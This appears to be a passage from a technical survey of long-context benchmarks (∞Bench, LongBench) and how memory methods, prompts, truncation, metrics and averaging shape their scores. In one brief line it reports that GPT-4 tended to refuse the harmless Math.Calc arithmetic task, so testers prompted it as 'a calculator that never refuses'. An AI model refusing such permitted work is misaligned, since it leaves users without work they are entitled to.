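En.Dia uses film and drama scripts. A marker replaces one randomly chosen occurrence of a character's name, and the model has to name the character. For example, the marker might replace the speaker's name before a line, and the model might be able to identify the speaker from the surrounding conversation. ∞Bench pads scripts shorter than 100,000 tokens with other scripts, so much of an input can be irrelevant text that looks just like the relevant part.

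### Code and mathematics

For Code.Debug, the authors took software packages of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens from PyPI, the public library of Python packages, and joined each package's files into one. Three of them then inserted an obvious error into one function of each package, such as an unclosed bracket, an infinite loop or a call with the wrong number of arguments. None of the models they first tried could find even the most obvious errors, so they made the task multiple choice, with four function names as the options. Searching the text for these names makes the task much easier, and the authors ask users not to do so.

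In Code.Run, the model reads a long list of small Python functions and must work out what one of them returns. If func_0(x) returns func_1(x) + 4, and func_1(x) returns x − 1, then func_0(3) is 6. Each function calls at most one other, and the chains are 2 to 10 calls deep, so the answer depends on about a dozen functions at most. But the question names only the first, so a single text search can miss the others, as with the director's birthplace in 2WikiMultihopQA.

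In Math.Find, the model must find one of seven values in a list of numbers: the three largest, the three smallest and the median. Finding the median requires information about the whole list. The largest and smallest values also depend on every number in principle, but a method might find them by selecting only numbers that look very large or very small.

Math.Calc gives the model a long expression of additions and subtractions and asks for the running total after each number. For 8 − 3 + 2 − 4, the correct output is 8, 5, 7, 3. The score depends on how many values are correct before the first mistake. Each step needs only the previous total and the next number, so a small token budget could be enough if the method always found the right place in the expression, but that is difficult over thousands of steps.

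### How much of the input each task needs

Zhang and colleagues sort their synthetic tasks by the ability each tests, such as locating information or tracking a changing state. Someone comparing memory methods also needs to know how much information an answer depends on and how easily a method can pick it out.

*Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi et al., 2024) proposes a similar pair of measures. Scope is the smallest amount of information needed to solve a task. Dispersion is how hard that information is to find, which increases when the information is obscure, thinly spread or stated in few places. The paper places key-value retrieval low on both and book summarization high on both, though it calls these placements subjective.

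Low dispersion seems the wrong description of KV for memory methods. A system that can match the identifier exactly can easily find the pair, but many methods choose tokens from compressed keys, where thousands of random identifiers may look alike. The labels Chen and colleagues use don't capture this difficulty either, since both PassKey and KV would count as needing only part of the input.

The table below therefore separates finding a distinctive fact from finding one among near-identical facts. It also gives the best results from 2024 and results from a more recent experiment on small token budgets. Scores for En.QA, Zh.QA and En.Sum measure overlap with a reference text, and those for Math.Calc measure how far a model gets before its first error. The other scores are accuracies in percent.

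| Reading demand | Task | GPT-4 (2024) | Best of seven other models (2024) | GLM-4-9B, full cache | GLM-4-9B, 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distinctive fact or place | PassKey | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | Number | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | En.Dia | 8.5 | 46.5 | 34.0 | 36.0 |
| One or more facts among near-identical ones | KV | 89.0 | 65.4 | 28.0 | 2.0 |
| | Code.Run | 23.3 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
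| Scattered facts | En.QA | 22.4 | 16.5 | 16.2 | 18.6 |
| | Zh.QA | 26.0 | 23.1 | 16.8 | 14.3 |
| | En.MC | 67.3 | 72.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| | Code.Debug | 37.1 | 22.1 | 32.0 | 38.0 |
| Whole input | En.Sum | 14.7 | 18.0 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| | Math.Find | 60.0 | 32.3 | 30.0 | 32.0 |
| | Math.Calc | 0.01 | 0.0 | – | – |

A few placements are debatable. En.Dia has a distinctive marker, but a model may also need to know how the characters speak elsewhere in the script. The four functions in Code.Debug are scattered, but the prompt names all of them, so they are much easier to find than the scattered facts in a novel.

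The last two columns come from *LOCKS* (Hwang, 2026). The base model, GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M, has nine billion parameters and a context window of about a million tokens. Hwang left out Math.Calc because some of the compared methods could not support its 30,000-token output. The 128-token column comes from an oracle that selects the blocks of tokens with the highest true attention scores, so it shows how much a small budget lowers performance when the selection is about as good as a block-selection method can make it.

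Only two scores clearly fall. KV drops from 28 to 2 and recovers fully only at a budget of 1,024 tokens. En.Sum drops from 27.6 to 17.8 and returns to the full-cache score only at 2,048 tokens, about 2% of a 100,000-token input. The other differences are within the error bars. Hwang's accuracies come in steps of two points, which suggests that each task has only 50 items. With so few items, accuracies around 30% are uncertain by about 13 points either way.

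Practical methods can do worse than the oracle on the retrieval tasks. Quest, which summarizes each block of keys by its highest and lowest values, matches full attention on PassKey with a score of 100 using 128 tokens, but scores 84 on Number. On KV, it scores 0 at every budget from 64 to 2,048 tokens.

The scattered-fact tasks show no clear loss, even though Zhang and colleagues designed the novel questions to defeat retrieval. There are several possible reasons:

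- The selection applies only during decoding. In prefill, the model has already read the whole book with ordinary attention, and information from distant chapters may have reached the tokens near the end of the prompt.
- Each key-value head in each layer has its own budget of 128 tokens, so the model as a whole can use many more.
- The full-cache scores leave little to lose on some tasks. GLM-4-9B gets only 16.2 on En.QA, and its 32% on Code.Debug is hard to distinguish from guessing.

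The first two reasons do not apply to external memory, so Hwang's results do not show that a RAG system could answer En.QA questions from 128 tokens of text.

Math.Find is the most surprising case because its score does not fall, even though the task nominally requires the whole list. If the seven questions are equally common, a model that can find only the largest and smallest numbers will score about 29%. GLM-4-9B scores 30%, so it may be failing on the questions that require more of the list, with or without a full cache.

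*RULER* gives clearer evidence about tasks that depend on the whole input. Hwang also tested Llama 3.1 8B on this suite, including on a task of identifying the most common words in a list. On inputs of 16K tokens, the model scores 87.4 with its full cache and 19.4 when the oracle selects 128 tokens. The full-cache score is high enough for the loss to show, unlike on LongBench's PassageCount. Comparing methods on ∞Bench's harder tasks likewise requires a base model that can already solve them.

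### The results of 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models advertised as having context windows of at least 128K tokens. The scores are now out of date, but later papers still refer to them.

GPT-4 scored 100 on PassKey, 89 on KV and close to 0 on Math.Calc. Zhang and colleagues released the first version of the paper in February 2024 and published a later version that August. Between the two, GPT-4's score changed from 22.2 to 22.4 on En.QA, from 23.1 to 26.0 on Zh.QA, and from 39.6 to 37.1 on Code.Debug. Other papers can therefore report different GPT-4 scores because they copied them from different versions.

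According to the repository, the best models can do the tasks with shorter inputs, so any drop in performance must come from length. Zhang and colleagues tested shorter versions of KV, Math.Find, Code.Run and En.Dia, and the models generally did better on them, which supports the claim for those four tasks. The claim is less convincing for Code.Debug, where GPT-4's score more than doubled with a change in the prompt's wording.

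Some of the low scores also have little to do with memory. On multiple-choice questions, any reply that did not name an option scored 0. Claude 2 scored 2.3 on Code.Debug and YaRN-Mistral scored 0.8, both far below the 25 that guessing would give, so they must usually have failed to name an option.

The scores on novels are hard to interpret for other reasons. MiniCPM-2.4B, a very small model, scored 15.7 on En.Sum, slightly ahead of GPT-4's 14.7. I take this as a sign that the metric separates good and bad summaries poorly, as on LongBench, not that the small model summarized the books better.

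Truncation is another problem. GPT-4's 128K window covers about two-thirds of an average En.QA input and 6% of an average Zh.QA input. The group removed the middle of inputs that were too long and joined the two ends. GPT-4 still scored higher on Zh.QA (26.0) than on En.QA. The two tasks use different books and languages, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the Zh.QA score cannot measure how well GPT-4 used two million tokens.

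### Facts in the middle of the input

Nelson Liu and colleagues had found that models often did worse when the relevant information was in the middle of the input than near either end, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect on Number, KV and En.Dia and found no consistent pattern. GPT-4 did better on KV when the answer came early, but better on En.Dia when it came late. Position made little difference to Claude 2. Kimi-Chat, a Chinese model with a claimed window of 200K tokens, did best when the answer was near the end. So did YaRN-Mistral, except on KV, where it always scored 0.

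The group suggested that the effect appears only with certain models and tasks. Liu and colleagues tested different models, mostly on questions about documents, with inputs of at most 16K tokens, about an eighth of the length of those in ∞Bench.

Later work supports part of this explanation. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) tested six models with windows of 8K to 128K tokens. They placed the relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of inputs that filled between 6% and 100% of the window. When the input filled no more than half the window, the models did worst with text in the middle. With longer inputs, the advantage of the beginning faded, and the models did better the closer the text was to the end.

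An average KV input fills about 95% of GPT-4's window, so on this account there should be no dip in the middle. The results for Kimi-Chat and YaRN-Mistral fit that account well, but GPT-4's bias toward early answers on KV does not, so length is probably only part of the explanation. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier studies and likewise concludes that the bias varies with the model, the input length and the task.

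*Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its main title with Liu and colleagues' paper, attributes the effect to training on a mix of tasks, some of which require recalling distant information and others recent information. On this view, the model has not lost the information in the middle, so a method that keeps the full cache might still recover it.

Truncation, by contrast, does remove the middle of the input. Kimi-Chat's score on KV drops steeply when the answer is in the middle, and Zhang and colleagues trace the drop to items where truncation had cut out the answer. In a comparison of memory methods, if the baseline receives a truncated input and the memory method processes all of it, the method will appear to fix "lost in the middle" even if the base model never had the problem.

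## Running the tests and scoring an answer

For each test item, the tester fills in a prompt template, optionally adds the model's chat format, truncates the prompt if it is too long, generates a response, extracts the answer and scores it. A different choice at any of these steps can change the score more than switching memory methods does. The table lists the official choices.

| Step | LongBench | ∞Bench |
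|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | One per dataset | One per task, with variants for different models |
| Chat format | On, except for few-shot learning and code | Chat models through their own interfaces; plain text for YaRN-Mistral |
| Over-long prompts | Middle truncation | Middle truncation |
| Decoding | Greedy | Default settings |
| Output limit in tokens | 32 for English multi-document QA, TriviaQA and synthetic tasks; 64 for MultiFieldQA, TREC, LSHT and code; 128 for NarrativeQA, Qasper, DuReader and SAMSum; 512 for summarization | For YaRN-Mistral: 3 for Math.Find; 5 for both code tasks; 6 for PassKey; 12 for Number; 40 for En.QA, Zh.QA, En.MC and En.Dia; 50 for KV; 1,200 for En.Sum; 30,000 for Math.Calc |
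| Metric | F1, ROUGE-L, edit similarity or accuracy | Accuracy, F1 or ROUGE-L-Sum |

The templates and output limits in the LongBench repository are defaults that users are invited to change to suit their model, so two papers can both report "LongBench" scores from different prompts.

### The prompt template

LongBench's templates are mostly written to keep answers short. The HotpotQA template includes an instruction to give only the answer. The few-shot templates don't repeat the instruction after the examples.

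For ∞Bench, Zhang and colleagues wrote prompt templates for each combination of model and task and tuned them on short dummy examples. YaRN-Mistral's templates usually end with the opening words of an answer, such as "The pass key is", so that the model only has to complete the sentence. GPT-4's template for Math.Calc describes the model as a calculator that never refuses, because GPT-4 tended to refuse the task with other templates.

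The wording of a prompt can change the score substantially. On Code.Debug, GPT-4 got 15.74% of the items right when told to think step by step and then name the faulty function. When told to find the four candidate functions, repeat their code, inspect it and then answer, it got 39.59%, or 37.06% in the paper's later version.

Some of this gain may come from the form of the answers. Guessing would score 25%, so GPT-4's lower score with the first prompt probably means it often failed to name an option in a form the scorer could read. Even measured from 25%, the second prompt adds 12 to 15 points, compared with LaProx's 2.9-point lead over SnapKV on LongBench.

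Methods therefore need identical prompts to be comparable. Even then, the prompt may favor one family of methods, so a ranking obtained with one of these prompts may not hold with the other. Repeating the code puts a copy of it among the most recent tokens, which most eviction rules keep. It also gives KV retrieval many more decoding steps to find the original.

Prompt templates also differ between papers. Zhang and colleagues' prompt for En.Sum is "Summarize the book below." *Moment-KV* (Jana, Nishad and Singh, 2026) instead asks for a one-page summary, much as LongBench does for GovReport. A summary's length affects its ROUGE score, so the two papers' En.Sum scores are not directly comparable.

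### The chat format

Chat models are trained on conversations in which special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. A chat template adds those tokens to a prompt. Bai and colleagues left the template off for the four few-shot datasets and the two code datasets, because a good answer there continues a pattern, but a chat model tends to reply conversationally. A model that opens with "Sure, here is the next line" gets little credit when the scorer uses only the first line.

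Some test programs make this exception easier than others. In the widely used lm-evaluation-harness, a single flag applies the chat format, according to its *Chat Templates* guide, so anyone following the official LongBench settings should run the six exempt datasets separately, without the flag. LOOM-Scope, another test program, has a setting that lists the tasks to exempt.

The ∞Bench testers had little control over the chat format. They ran GPT-4 through OpenAI's API and entered every item for Claude 2 and Kimi-Chat by hand on a web page. Entering the Claude 2 items took three testers several weeks.

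### Truncation

If a prompt has $L$ tokens and the limit is $M$, middle truncation keeps the first half of the limit and the last half:

$$S_{1:L}\;\to\;\left[\,S_{1:\lfloor M/2\rfloor}\,;\;S_{L-\lfloor M/2\rfloor+1:L}\,\right]$$

The LongBench paper gives the start of the second part as $L-\lfloor M/2\rfloor-1$, presumably a misprint, since it would keep two tokens too many.

The limit on prompt length must be slightly below the context window, because the answer and any chat tokens also need space. An example run in LOOM-Scope's LongBench instructions uses a limit of 31,500 tokens, which would leave 1,268 free in a 32K window.

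Both groups chose this method because instructions and questions usually come at the beginning or end of a prompt. According to the LongBench repository, it affects performance less than other ways of truncating. But it can delete the answer, as happened with Kimi-Chat on KV. The average KV input has 121,100 tokens, so these items should have fit in Kimi-Chat's claimed 200K window. Either Kimi-Chat's tokenizer produced far more tokens than the one used to calculate the published lengths, or the web page accepted less text than the company claimed. Testers therefore can't rely on published lengths to know which items will be truncated.

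On PassKey, truncation to fit a 32K window removes 73% of an average input. The keys are evenly spaced, so only about 27% of them remain, and a model that found every remaining key would score about 27. A memory method that reads the whole input could score 100 with the same base model.

A full-context baseline does not cover the full context if its prompts are truncated. Jana and colleagues compare their eviction method on En.Sum with "Full Cache", but they truncate novels that exceed the model's window. At the repository's average of 171,500 tokens, a 128K window leaves out about a quarter of the book. Their comparison between methods is still fair because the same text is missing for all of them, but it can't show how well any of them summarizes a whole novel.

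Truncation removes less of the input on LongBench, but it still affects scores. Bai and colleagues cut the inputs to 4K and 8K tokens for three models, and two of them, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k and ChatGLM2-6B-32k, scored higher when given more of the text.

Implementations also differ in how they truncate long prompts. Inspect Evals counts tokens for OpenAI's GPT models, but for others it estimates a limit in characters and moves the cut to a natural break in the text. Its developers found no significant difference between the two methods. A settings file in a copy of the InfLLM code selects a truncation option called "suffix", so a reader has to check the code to learn which part of the prompt is kept. A good report would give the share of items in each dataset that were too long. For PassKey, Number and KV, a tester can also search the truncated prompt for the correct answer and count how often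 it is missing.

### Generating the response

LongBench uses greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. This removes random variation between runs. For ∞Bench, Zhang and colleagues used default settings, which for GPT-4 included random sampling, so small differences between its scores can be due to chance.

The output limits are too short for a model to write much before its answer. PassKey's limit of 6 tokens has room for five digits but not for "The pass key you asked about is". This limit works for YaRN-Mistral because its template already supplies the opening words. On Code.Debug, YaRN-Mistral's template asked it to repeat the code of four functions, but then ended with "The correct option is:", which suggests a single-letter answer. The output limit was 5 tokens. These conflicting instructions may be one reason the model got only 3 of 394 items right.

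With LongBench's limit of 32 tokens for HotpotQA, a model that reasons at length first would run out of space before it reached an answer. The tester has to switch the reasoning off, or raise the limit and remove the reasoning before scoring. Raising the limit also gives KV retrieval more decoding steps, as the longer Code.Debug prompt does.

### Extracting the answer

For LongBench's few-shot tasks, the scorer keeps only the first line of the response. For code, it tries to skip comments and formatting by taking the first line that contains no backtick, "#" or "//". In Python, "//" is also the operator for whole-number division, so a model that correctly predicts `mid = (low + high) // 2` gets no credit for it.

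For the synthetic tasks, the code collects every number in the response and gives the share that are correct, although the metric is nominally exact match, which would require the response to be identical to the reference. If the right answer is 7, "Paragraph 7" scores 1, but "Of the 30 paragraphs, it is Paragraph 7" scores 0.5. For TREC and LSHT, the code looks for every class name in the response. If the right one is among them, the score is 1 divided by the number of class names found.

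Zhang and colleagues warn that their exact-match scores depend on the prompts and on how the scorer parses answers, and that new models may need new versions of both. The Inspect Evals developers changed the Code.Debug prompt to ask more explicitly for a single letter, because models wrote so much extra text that their answers could not be scored accurately. On En.Dia, the developers tried a prompt that described the character's name as having been "replaced" and checked whether the right name appeared anywhere in the response. When the right name was "ACE", any response containing the word "replaced" counted as correct, because "replaced" contains "ace".

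Rerunning ∞Bench can change the scores on some tasks much more than on others. LOOM-Scope compares its own scores for ChatGLM3-6B-128k, a small chat model, with the originally published ones. Both scores are 80.68 on Number, and they differ by less than two points on PassKey, but on Code.Debug the new score is 28.05 and the old one is 7.36. The new Code.Debug score is close to what guessing would give, so the model probably couldn't find the errors in either run. The 20-point difference probably came from whether the scorer could extract its answers.

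### The metrics and their biases

Token F1 compares the words of the response with those of the reference answer. LongBench first puts both in lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". The same cleaning steps appear in the code of PyTerrier, a toolkit for text search, which credits them to the evaluation script of SQuAD, an older question-answering test. If the response then has $p$ words, the reference has $r$, and they share $c$, precision is $c/p$, recall is $c/r$ and

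$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2c}{p+r}$$

Word order doesn't affect the score. When an item has several acceptable answers, the score comes from the one that matches best. For Chinese, a program divides the text into words before scoring.

Suppose the reference is "the Danish Maritime Museum" and a model responds "According to the report, the painting now hangs in the Danish Maritime Museum." After cleaning, the response has ten words and the reference has three, all of which appear in the response. Recall is 1 but precision is 0.3, so F1 is 6/13, or about 0.46.

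ROUGE-L does take word order into account. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this subsequence has length $\ell$, the balanced form of the score is $2\ell/(p+r)$. For example, if the reference is "the council approved the budget after a long debate", which has nine words, a model might write "after a long debate on Monday evening the members of the council voted to approve the budget", which has 17. The longest common subsequence has four words, either "after a long debate" or "the council the budget", so the score is 8/26, or 0.31.

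Edit similarity, used for code, measures how closely two lines match. It is calculated by counting the single-character insertions and deletions needed to turn one line into the other, dividing that count by the combined length of the two lines, and subtracting the result from 1.

The table puts these examples, which are invented, next to wrong answers. Scores are in percent.

| Metric | Reference | Response | Correct? | Score |
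|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | the Danish Maritime Museum | Danish Maritime Museum | Yes | 100 |
| | | According to the report, the painting now hangs in the Danish Maritime Museum. | Yes | 46 |
| | | National Maritime Museum | No | 67 |
| ROUGE-L | the council approved the budget after a long debate | after a long debate on Monday evening the members of the council voted to approve the budget | Yes | 31 |
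| | | the council rejected the budget after a long debate | No | 89 |
| Edit similarity | `return self.width * self.height` | `return self.width + self.height` | No | 97 |

On both text metrics, a wrong answer can score higher than a correct but wordy one. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that F1 and ROUGE-L may underrate models that tend to write longer responses. Comparisons of memory methods avoid much of this bias because they use the same base model throughout, but a method can change how the model writes, for example by discarding the instruction to answer briefly. If a method turned one perfect answer in 20 into the longer museum sentence, the dataset's score would fall by 2.7 points even though the model had lost no information from the document.

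In ∞Bench's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the metric for En.QA and Zh.QA is "ROUGE F1", but the code computes token F1. The two are closer than their names suggest, because the simplest version of ROUGE also counts shared words. En.Sum uses ROUGE-L-Sum, which splits the texts at line breaks, finds the best matches for each line of the reference and combines them, so two summaries with the same words but different line breaks can get different scores.

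### Using a language model as the judge

A judge model could read the question, the reference and the response, and decide whether the response is right. It should accept the long sentence about the museum but not the summary in which the council rejected the budget. In 2023, Bai and colleagues expected a judge model to reduce the problem, but they decided against using one because it could be slow and judge models have their own biases.

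Cost is now a weaker objection to using judge models. A judge that has the reference answer does not need to read the document, so each decision takes a few hundred tokens, compared with thousands for the test item. Bias is a more serious objection. Judge models can favor longer answers, which would reward wordiness instead of penalizing it. Some evaluations have the judge choose between two responses and report how often each system wins, which makes them particularly vulnerable to this bias. Asking the judge only whether a short answer agrees with the reference reduces the risk.

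Scores from a judge also can't be compared with F1 scores from older papers, or with scores from a different judge or another version of the same one. For QA, reporting both F1 and judged accuracy is most informative. If a method lowers F1 but not judged accuracy, it has probably changed little except the wording of the answers. For summaries, a judge has to weigh many statements at once, so its verdicts need checking against human ones. *LongBench v2* avoids these problems by using only multiple-choice questions.

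For HelloBench, a writing test without reference texts, Jana and colleagues computed ROUGE-L using the output of Llama 3.1 70B as the reference. This score measures how closely a text resembles Llama's wording, which is at best loosely related to the text's quality.

### Signs of a broken run

Most of these failures show up in the scores, including some in published tables. Someone running the tests can confirm them by reading a few dozen raw responses.

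- A score near zero on an easy task is suspicious. PassKey is easy for any model that can handle the length. Zhang and colleagues also tried RWKV-4-World-7B, a model of a different design trained on sequences of 4K tokens, and it scored 0 on PassKey because its output was unintelligible. That zero was real, but it reflected the length of the input and would have said nothing about a memory method.
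- A multiple-choice score well below chance usually means that the scorer could not read the answers. Guessing would give between about 21% and 29% on Code.Debug's 394 items in 19 runs out of 20, and between 19% and 31% on En.MC's 229. GPT-4's 15.74% with the first prompt falls below that range, as does ChatGLM3-6B-128k's 10.48% on En.MC.
- One dataset may be far below its usual range while similar ones look normal. In the LongBench paper, InternLM-7B-8k scored 9.7 on GovReport, where the other seven models scored between 23.2 and 32.4, yet it got a fairly ordinary 22.8 on MultiNews. Llama2-7B-chat-4k scored 0.2 on VCSUM. It may have summarized the Chinese meetings in English, which would share almost no words with the references.
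- Different methods should not get identical scores on a hard task. Jana and colleagues combined two ways of compressing the prompt's cache, SnapKV and PyramidKV, with several ways of handling the answer's cache. On a set of arithmetic problems, the two columns agree to two decimal places in all five rows, from 27.75 down to 22.56. The two rules keep different tokens, so it is likely that one column is a copy or that the switch between them had no effect. EM-LLM's constant score on Code.Debug raises a similar question.
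- Failed requests can pass for wrong answers. A user report on the LongBench repository, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / thudm/longbench issues and pull requests*, shows a server with a limit of 131,072 tokens rejecting a request for 351,430. No item in the original LongBench is that long, so the user was probably running *LongBench v2* without truncation. If a script records an empty response after such an error, the item scores 0 like any wrong answer.

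The easiest safeguard is to run the base model with its full cache first and compare its score on each dataset with published scores for the same model. If Llama 3.1 8B scores 60 on PassageRetrieval-en, where *Double-P* reports 97.7, the fault is in the prompt, the truncation or the scorer, and testing a memory method is pointless until the tester has found it.

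## How dataset scores become one average

A LongBench run produces up to 21 scores and an ∞Bench run up to 12, and papers often rank methods by a single average. That average depends on which datasets are included and how much weight each one gets. Either choice can reverse the order of two methods, even if their answers stay the same.

### The official rules

Bai and colleagues average LongBench in two steps. They take the mean of the datasets in each category, then the mean of the six category means, which makes the overall score a macro-average. If category $c$ has $n_c$ datasets and dataset $j$ scores $s_j$, the formula is

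$$\text{overall}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{c=1}^{6}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j\in c}s_j$$

A dataset's weight therefore depends on how many others share its category. Each of the two code datasets counts for 1/12 of the total, each of the three synthetic ones for 1/18, and each of the rest for 1/24. A flat average would give each dataset 1/21.

GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scores 44.7 by the official rule and 43.5 by a flat average. The official rule gives more weight to code and synthetic tasks, on which the model averages 54.1 and 51.0, both above its overall score.

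LongBench also has separate English and Chinese averages, and both include the code datasets. The English average covers 16 datasets, with only two in the synthetic category. As one of those two, PassageCount, which even full attention fails, counts for 1/12 of the average.

One argument for the macro-average is that a flat average would count much the same evidence several times in the larger categories, since Bai and colleagues found higher correlations between datasets of the same category. The drawback for memory methods is that the macro-average raises the weight of code from 2/21 of the score to 1/6, although most of what a model needs for the code tasks is at the end of the prompt.

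∞Bench uses a flat average. Zhang and colleagues add the 12 task scores and divide by 12.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

Both suites average scores from different metrics. A point of ROUGE-L on a summary counts the same as a point of accuracy on passage retrieval, though the two are not equally easy to gain or lose. The table shows the range of scores among the eight models from 2023 in each LongBench category, and how much of the overall score that range accounts for.

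| Category | Weight of each dataset | Lowest and highest category mean | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-document QA | 1/24 | 21.4 to 45.1 | 4.0 points |
| Multi-document QA | 1/24 | 16.2 to 36.2 | 3.3 points |
| Summarization | 1/24 | 15.2 to 24.8 | 1.6 points |
| Few-shot learning | 1/24 | 41.3 to 57.6 | 2.7 points |
| Synthetic | 1/18 | 3.3 to 51.0 | 8.0 points |
| Code completion | 1/12 | 36.4 to 54.1 | 3.0 points |

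The six categories have equal weight, but the synthetic tasks had five times as much influence on the ranking as summarization did.

The three retrieval tasks make up a quarter of ∞Bench but contribute 24.1 of the 45.6 points in GPT-4's average. Systems often score nearly the same on PassKey, Number and Math.Calc, so these tasks add little more than a constant to each average and shrink the differences produced by other tasks. Even GLM-4-9B's near-total failure on KV with Hwang's 128-token budget would lower a 12-task average by only about two points.

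Scoring failures also affect the average. Claude 2's average would have been 1.9 points higher if it had guessed on Code.Debug in a format the scorer could parse.

A tester could instead divide each score by the full-context baseline's score and average the ratios. This puts the metrics on one scale, but it exaggerates small differences where the baseline is low. If a method lowers PassageCount from 8.5 to 6.5, a difference of four questions in 200, that counts as a 24% loss.

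### Rankings that hang on one task

LongChat-v1.5-7B-32k and Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k are both fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B. LongChat averages 31.6 on LongBench and Vicuna averages 30.5. Excluding the synthetic category raises the averages to 35.3 and 35.6, which puts Vicuna ahead.

LongChat's 1.1-point lead over Vicuna comes from a single dataset, PassageRetrieval-en, where LongChat scores 30.5 and Vicuna scores 4.5. At a weight of 1/18, this difference adds 1.4 points to LongChat's lead. A flat average over all 21 datasets puts the two models almost level, at 30.3 and 30.1.

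In the first published results for ∞Bench, a single task, En.Dia, also determines which of two models ranks higher. Claude 2 leads Kimi-Chat 37.1 to 34.7, but without En.Dia it trails 36.2 to 36.8. Claude 2 correctly named 46.5% of the masked characters in that task, and Kimi-Chat 11.5%. A macro-average over the suite's five domains would increase the task's influence, because En.Dia is the only dialogue task and its weight would rise from 1/12 to 1/5. Claude 2's lead would then widen to 35.4 against 28.3.

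The choice of averaging rule matters even more for memory methods, whose scores tend to be closer together. *Distance-KV* (Shang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an eviction method that learns in advance which distances matter to each attention head, then discards the cache entries at other distances after prefill. The paper tests the method on all 21 LongBench datasets but reports a flat average. On Llama 3.1 8B, Distance-KV scores 47.30 and DuoAttention, an earlier method that makes one decision about what to keep for each whole head, scores 46.92.

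Applying the official rule to Shang and colleagues' category scores reverses the order, with DuoAttention at 49.30 and Distance-KV at 49.27. DuoAttention does better on code, 65.3 to 61.2, and code has more weight under this rule. The result is best read as a tie, since full attention gets 49.36 by the same rule. On the paper's other two base models, Distance-KV stays ahead of the other compression methods under both rules. Shang and colleagues do average over categories for SCBench, a different suite of long-input tests, so readers need to check the rule for each table, even within one paper.

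### What "LongBench" covers in a given paper

Many papers use only some of the datasets. The next table shows three models' averages, recalculated from the 2023 scores for dataset selections like those found in papers. The models' answers are the same in every row.

| Datasets | Averaging | GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | LongChat | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | Macro | 44.7 | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| All 21 | Flat | 43.5 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
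| 18, without synthetic | Macro | 43.4 | 35.3 | 35.6 |
| 5 Chinese and 2 code | Macro | 44.5 | 23.9 | 26.4 |
| 16 English and code | Macro | 44.0 | 34.3 | 31.9 |
| 16 English and code | Flat | 43.7 | 34.2 | 32.6 |
| 15, also without PassageCount | Flat | 46.4 | 36.4 | 34.4 |
| 13, as in *Double-P* | Flat | 45.1 | 34.5 | 31.0 |
| 6 English QA | Flat | 39.2 | 24.6 | 23.3 |
| 5 English QA, without MultiFieldQA | Flat | 36.6 | 21.3 | 20.3 |

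LongChat's LongBench score can range from 21.3 to 36.4, depending on how the dataset scores are averaged. Leaving out PassageCount alone raises GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k's unweighted average over the English datasets by 2.6 points, which is about the size of LaProx's lead over SnapKV in Mai and Kim's comparison on 16 datasets.

The selection of datasets can even change within a paper. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2026) presents Louver, a KV-retrieval method that finds every key whose match with the query exceeds a threshold. In the main LongBench comparison, on Llama 3.1 8B with a budget of 10% of the cache, the average covers the six English QA datasets. Louver gets 41.8 and full attention gets 41.7. In a later comparison, with the cache in CPU memory and a budget of 15%, the "LongBench" average leaves out MultiFieldQA-en, and Louver gets 38.9.

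Louver's average in the main comparison, recalculated on those five datasets, is 39.2, which is consistent with the later result, but the individual scores differ widely. Louver gets 16.2 on NarrativeQA in the main comparison and 31.9 in the later one, while its score on 2WikiMultihopQA falls from 47.1 to 32.5. A somewhat larger budget is unlikely to explain both changes, so the two runs probably differed in some other way, such as the prompts or the items used.

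Datasets with the same name can differ between papers. *Dynamic Chunking and Selection for Reading Comprehension of Ultra-Long Context* (Sheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a method that splits a document where its subject changes and trains a classifier to choose the useful pieces. It uses 12 QA datasets, six of which share names with LongBench datasets. But its versions of MultiFieldQA-en run from 16K to 256K tokens, while LongBench's averages about 7,000.

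∞Bench averages also depend on which tasks are included. GPT-4's average in the first published results is 45.6 over all 12 tasks, 49.8 over Hwang's 11 and 54.2 over the nine in Inspect Evals.

Jana and colleagues use only En.Sum and report the results only in a chart. This choice makes sense because their method compresses the cache entries of the answer, and most other ∞Bench answers are only a few tokens long. But a result on En.Sum can't substitute for a result on the full suite. In the 2024 results, Kimi-Chat scores higher than GPT-4 on En.Sum, 17.9 to 14.7, but its full average is 11 points lower.

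### Sampling error

Each dataset is a sample of the questions its makers could have used, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ items, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 84% on 200 items has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.84\times0.16/200}$, or 2.6 points. The 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so the model's accuracy on an unlimited supply of such questions could plausibly be from 79% to 89%. Greedy decoding makes a rerun give the same score, but it doesn't reduce this error.

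∞Bench tasks have between 50 and 590 items. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 7.1 points with 50 items, 3.5 with 200 and 2.1 with 590.

For F1, ROUGE-L and edit similarity, the standard error is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The accuracy formula gives an upper limit, because scores between 0 and 1 with a given mean vary most when every item gets either 0 or 1. The standard error for summaries is usually well below this limit, since few summaries score near 0 or 1.

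An average over many datasets is more precise than any of its parts. If dataset $j$ has weight $w_j$ and standard error $\text{SE}_j$, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{overall}}=\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,\text{SE}_j^2}$$

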